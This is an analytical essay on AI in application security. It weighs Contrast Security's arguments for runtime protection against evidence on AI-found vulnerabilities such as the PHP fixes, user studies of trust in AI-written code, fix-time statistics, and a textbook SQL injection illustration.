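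The company's marketing goes further than the test does. Contrast Security's *Mythos finds the flaw. Contrast stops the exploit* puts the cost of AI scanning at $200,000 a year for one application, a figure that assumes several full scans a day. By the staff's own figures, weekly scans would cost about $16,000 a year, and a team could presumably scan only the code that had changed. The same page quotes a cost of under $2,000 for an AI to build one working exploit, so it presents AI as less expensive for attackers than for defenders.

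A stronger model can also change what triage involves. The security company Tenable ran frontier models on its own code for a month, and its *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the work found bugs and proved them real with reproducible exploits. An engineer who receives a working exploit does not need half an hour to decide whether the flaw exists. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number and severity of findings still varied by up to 30 percent between runs. That variation is a serious drawback for a company that wants to know whether it has found everything, but it matters much less to one that wants a short list of flaws that are certainly worth fixing.

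### The PHP emergency

Williams's claim about discovery faced a much larger test in October 2026. On the 21st, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. OpenAI presented this as a success for AI discovery, saying that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

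The security firm Quarkslab had spent two months in 2024 auditing PHP's source code, partly by hand (The PHP Foundation, *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, 2025). Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) dates one of the two vulnerabilities to that year. PHP's engineers knew of the problem but could not agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking existing programs, creating new weaknesses or requiring changes to other people's extensions. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

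On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both vulnerabilities after AI-assisted reviews of the code. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two in their own audits. The foundation says the reports made the full impact clear, and fixing the problem became its security team's top priority, but the release still took another ten weeks.

The 2024 flaw is a fair example of Williams's point, since people had known about it for about two years and the hard part was fixing it. But AI did more here than add alerts, because the reviews established how dangerous the flaw was. Williams says AI cannot make that judgement without sensors in the running application. Four teams also found the same two vulnerabilities, so the 5 percent agreement in Contrast's test may be a poor guide to the most serious flaws.

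The case also weakens his argument about cost. Unlike a search of one company's internal program, a search of PHP benefits millions of websites, so even 50 times the price of a conventional scan would be trivial per site. AI discovery seems most likely to pay for itself in shared code like this, and third-party components also contain most of the old critical vulnerabilities. After each discovery, though, every company that uses the component still has to install an update.

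## Trust in AI-written code and protection after release

Reviewers miss vulnerabilities when they have too much code to read, and they can also miss them when they trust the code too much. Over-trust means checking AI-written code less than its flaw rate warrants. It would let more vulnerabilities into production even at a company with plenty of reviewers. That would strengthen Williams's case, but he has made little use of this argument. When Hughes raised over-trust on Contrast Security's podcast, Williams did not pursue it, and his own warning there about AI and false alarms concerned trust in scanners. Contrast Security's unsigned glossary entry *Vibe Coding* does warn of "catastrophic risk" when developers accept AI-written code uncritically.

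### Whether people trust AI-written code too much

Much of the discussion about over-trusting AI-written code goes back to an experiment by Perry and colleagues, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They gave 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Some had an assistant running on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current coding agent. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. According to a summary in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), participants who trusted the AI less and worked harder on their prompts wrote more secure code. Their distrust may have led them to write more secure code, or people who know more about security may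 trust assistants less.

Sandoval and colleagues also used Codex, and found that programmers with an assistant made at most 10 percent more critical errors than those without one. Their 58 students wrote a linked list, a basic data structure, in C. Since both experiments used the same model, the tasks probably explain much of the difference between the results. Both experiments are now dated, because neither involved anything like a current agent.

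Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested a newer assistant, GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o. They hired 44 professional Java developers, who each did one task with Copilot and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program read a Gmail inbox through OAuth, which grants access without handing over the user's password. The researchers told the developers that security would count, and two reviewers checked the code by hand. None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Developers recognised that their code was insecure in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these self-assessments.

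So these developers were overconfident about code written with Copilot, but also about code they had written themselves. Copilot had a clearer effect on how much of the code worked. With it, 20 of 22 developers got the OAuth task working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 in 62 minutes without it. Twice as many developers therefore ended up with a program that worked and was insecure. This is a small example of Williams's volume argument, which does not depend on over-trust.

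In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched them do security-relevant tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them mentioned security in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. They trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code, and the more experienced groups did not reliably do better. The researchers think people who ask an assistant for a feature put off thinking about security until review, when it competes with deadlines. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the study suggests how a developer who understands SQL injection could still accept a vulnerable query.

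Developers may also overrate how well they review AI-written code. *Insecure by design?*, a January 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues from the University of Regensburg and elsewhere, cites interviews in which developers were confident of catching flaws in AI output but did worse than they expected. The paper has no new user data and relies partly on Perry and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

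Developers probably now express more scepticism about AI. In a 2024 GitHub survey of 2,000 coders, reported by CyberScoop, practically everyone expected AI to make software more secure. Rahman, Alam and colleagues later surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), and 64.9 percent said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If doubts remained, 43.9 percent would block approval of AI-written changes, compared with 19.4 percent for human ones. These figures are self-reported, though, and Rahman and colleagues also cite research on real projects in which many agent-written pull requests got no human review.

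Singh and colleagues tested behaviour directly by asking 385 developers whether to accept a code change labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. This makes Apiiro's finding that AI-assisted developers put more commits into each pull request seem more worrying than any special trust in AI-written code.

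### Trust in AI-written fixes

On Techstrong TV in April 2026, a speaker, probably Williams (the transcript has no speaker labels), complained that people trust AI too little. The speaker said security staff are uncomfortable with AI-written fixes even where developers use AI to write the code, "which is kind of crazy".

He has a point, since a fix starts from a known flaw, which gives the reviewer something definite to check. But the resistance is less odd than it sounds, because the developers who accept AI-written code are often not the security staff who hesitate over fixes. A fix also changes a program that customers already depend on, and that concern held up PHP's engineers.

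AI also repairs some flaws much better than others. Mousavi and colleagues returned to their participants' chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings but added only 42 percent of the missing checks on the server's name. It neither fixed nor mentioned three of the protections missing from the OAuth code.

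Williams told Pandagle in 2025 that Contrast sends developers an AI-generated pull request with an explanation and a test case, and "all they have to do is accept it". Later in the same interview he said the pull request is "for the developer to review". IBM, a Contrast partner, also describes developers reviewing and merging the fixes. So the process includes review, but the sales pitch is that it takes hardly any time. Williams promises that security work drops to "a few clicks a month", and IBM says a job of eight or nine hours now takes three minutes. Nobody can properly review a change to a login system in a few clicks. Developers who take the pitch literally will over-trust the fixes, which Contrast's own glossary warns against.

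The test case is a weaker safeguard than it seems. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the organisation Williams helped to start, warns that tests give no independent assurance when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. Suppose the AI repairs the login page described earlier, and its test enters `admin' --` as the name and checks that the login fails. A bad fix that merely deletes double hyphens would pass. An attacker could then enter `admin` as the name and `' OR '1'='1` as the password, and the database would receive:

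```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' AND password = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The last condition is always true, so the query matches every user and the attacker gets in.

Runtime evidence is more independent because it comes from sensors rather than from the model that wrote the fix. It can show that a user's text reached the query, and by what route. That proves the flaw existed, but not that the repair is complete. To check the repair, somebody has to try several different attacks on the new version and see whether any still changes the query.

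Many of these fixes should at least be small. Switching to a parameterised query changes a couple of lines, and Singh and colleagues' result suggests that people judge simple changes better. A developer who reads those lines and tries a second attack has good reason to accept the fix. Many reviewers say they already work this way. Of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 55.2 percent counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, compared with 28.5 percent for a human-written one.

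### How runtime protection blocks an attack

Williams's remedy assumes that some vulnerabilities will get past everybody. Suppose the vulnerable login page is in production with sensors inside the program, and an attacker enters `admin' --` as the name. On Contrast Security's podcast he explained how ADR handles this kind of request, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The request passes a web application firewall (WAF), a filter in front of the program. The WAF sees only the request, and honest users have apostrophes in their names too, so a cautious company lets it through. Buckwalter said that when she ran a WAF she blocked only the most obvious attacks, for fear of turning away legitimate traffic.
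2. The program reads the name from the form, and a sensor registers it as untrusted data.
3. The login function joins the name into the query, and the sensor follows it there.
4. Just before the query goes to the database, the sensor checks whether the user's text has changed its meaning. It has, because the password check is gone.
5. The sensor blocks the query, so the database never receives it and the login fails. The security team gets a record of the attack.

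If the page had used a parameterised query, the sensor would have let the same text through. Williams calls such failed attempts probes and says they make up more than 99 percent of attacks. According to Contrast Security's 2026 summary, each application faces 11,382 attacks a month, of which 42 reach and trigger a real vulnerability.

He also wants developers to prioritize fixes based on this evidence. He told Pandagle that a scanner may rate an SQL injection flaw as critical without detecting that only an administrator can reach it. Sensors can supply that information and show whether anyone is attacking the flaw. He would start with the roughly 5 percent of vulnerabilities that matter most in production and share what the company learns there with developers.

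Williams's example of a waste of developers' time is log injection, which he called "pretty much unexploitable in any environment". Log injection is also one of the four vulnerability types in Veracode's test, and models did worst on it. So by Williams's standard, part of the failure rate that people cite against AI assistants hardly matters.

### How long fixes and exploits take

Williams's other main reason for runtime protection is that attackers move faster than the people fixing the software. He and Contrast have cited several figures for how long fixes take, which differ mostly because they measure different things.

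| Fix time | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 84 days | Contrast Security, 2025 data | Average for critical vulnerabilities |
| 92 days | Contrast Security, 2026 data | Average for critical vulnerabilities |
| About 190 days | Williams on Contrast Security's podcast | "Industry average", from memory |
| Six months | Williams on Techstrong TV | Average for vulnerabilities in general |
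| 252 days | Veracode's 2025 data, in Cyentia's analysis | Time until half of all flaws are fixed |
| 243 days | Veracode's 2026 data, in Cyentia's summary | Time until half of all flaws are fixed |

Williams does not mention the 252 days in Contrast Security's video. The video's blurb calls them an average, but the number is a half-life. The average is probably longer, because some flaws stay open for years. If a team fixes 10 percent of its remaining flaws every month, which is Cyentia's figure for the median organisation, half of them are gone after about 200 days, but the average flaw lasts about 300. Contrast's figures are much lower because they cover only critical vulnerabilities, which teams presumably fix first. Williams said "don't know" before giving his figure of 190 days, but it is close to the median of six to seven months for mature teams in Veracode's *What the 2026 Verizon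 DBIR Reveals About the State of Application Security*.

*Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours* (Alger, 2026) reports very different results from a survey of more than 900 security practitioners, in which 74 percent said they fix high-severity flaws in production within one to seven days. They may have been thinking of emergencies or of what company policy requires. Records from scans and running programs are probably a better guide to ordinary practice.

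Contrast Security's *Software Under Siege 2025* (2025) reports that attackers take five days to exploit a vulnerability after its disclosure. In Contrast Security's *How AI Code Assistants Change Application Security*, Milstein subtracts this from the 84 days to get a 79-day "exposure gap". Data from Rapid7, another security company, gives the five-day figure some outside support. Rapid7 measured how long serious vulnerabilities took to get from publication to the US government's list of those known to be exploited, and found that the median had fallen from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61 to 28.5. Markovic cites a tracker called Zero Day Clock, which put the 2018 mean time to exploit at more than two years. By 2025, attackers took three weeks or less to weaponise most of the vulnerabilities they exploited.

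Attackers have clearly become faster, but the subtraction doesn't work for most of the code Williams is worried about. The five days begin when somebody publishes a vulnerability, usually in software that many companies share, and Rapid7's figures leave out vulnerabilities that nobody exploited. A flaw in a company's own login page doesn't normally get published, so attackers have to find it first. AI may shorten that search, but the 79 days don't measure it. They describe the danger from an outdated library better than the danger from a function that an AI assistant wrote last week.

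### What runtime protection cannot do

A sensor can recognise SQL injection because a user's text should never change a query. No such general rule exists for business-logic flaws, such as letting a customer use a coupon twice or transfer ownership of an account without permission. In these cases the program runs as written, and Williams conceded to Pandagle that there are "no perfect automated defenses" against them. Contrast's sensors can show a team which authorisation checks a program makes, but somebody still has to notice that one is wrong.

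Several of the flaws that Mousavi and colleagues found would also get past the check in the login example. None of the 44 developers in their study made the program confirm that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker on the network could pose as the server. This attack doesn't require hostile text in a query, so the sensor has no altered query to block.

Coverage can also depend on the programming language. CVE Shield, Contrast Security's ADR feature for known vulnerabilities, covered 60 critical vulnerabilities in Java when it was announced. The company planned to support Go, Node.js, .NET and Python in the second half of 2026.

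Blocking an attack leaves the vulnerability in the code. If somebody turns the sensor off, or copies the function into a program without one, the login page is vulnerable again. Williams says protection gives teams time to make the repair as part of normal development. It also gives them a reason to delay the repair. The average time to repair critical vulnerabilities rose from 84 to 92 days between Contrast's two reports, which does not suggest that its sensors have made repairs fast. These averages are also hard to reconcile with Williams's claim that most teams using Contrast clear their backlog in a few weeks.

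Most of the evidence for runtime protection also comes from Contrast. Williams told Pandagle that fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities Contrast reports are false alarms. In Contrast Security's video he said that 80 percent of application attacks get past endpoint detection and response (EDR), which watches the computer rather than the program. Both figures may well be true, but Contrast can count only the attacks its sensors recognise, so its totals cannot show how many they miss. The number of attacks that reached a real vulnerability fell between the two reports, from 81 to 42 per application each month. That does not fit very well with the company's message that AI is overwhelming defenders.

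### Prevention before release

Prevention also works on flaws that sensors cannot block, and it leaves no vulnerability to guard. That is a better argument for it than the usual one, that early repairs cost less. Veracode, which sells scanning, says a flaw caught during development costs a fraction as much to fix as one found in production, but Hughes said on the podcast that the studies people cite for this are "debatable or questionable at best".

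In the survey that Alger reports, nearly half of the respondents who had suffered a production incident said it involved a vulnerability their security team had found before release. Both sides can cite this result, since fixing the vulnerability might well have prevented the incident, but finding it before release did not get it fixed.

Williams replies that the industry has tried prevention for at least 25 years and "it hasn't worked and it's not going to work". He meant trying to remove every vulnerability before release, and he is probably right about that. However, some methods prevent vulnerabilities without finding and fixing them one at a time.

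In Mousavi and colleagues' encryption task, for example, half of the 44 developers used Copilot. Java's standard tools check a server's certificate automatically unless the developer overrides them, and 41 of the developers left that check alone. Checking the server's name takes extra code, and nobody wrote it. The results apparently differed because only the certificate check was the default. A safe default protects code without adding to anyone's backlog, whether a person or an AI writes the code.

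Williams does not seem to oppose this kind of prevention. On Techstrong TV he said everybody knows they should design software to be secure, but they are "too busy feeding the hamster wheel" of finding and fixing flaws. He blames a market that does not demand security. He welcomed the European Union's Product Liability Directive, which treats software like any other product and lets people hold its makers liable. Without such a change, he expects most companies to keep doing little more than compliance rules require.
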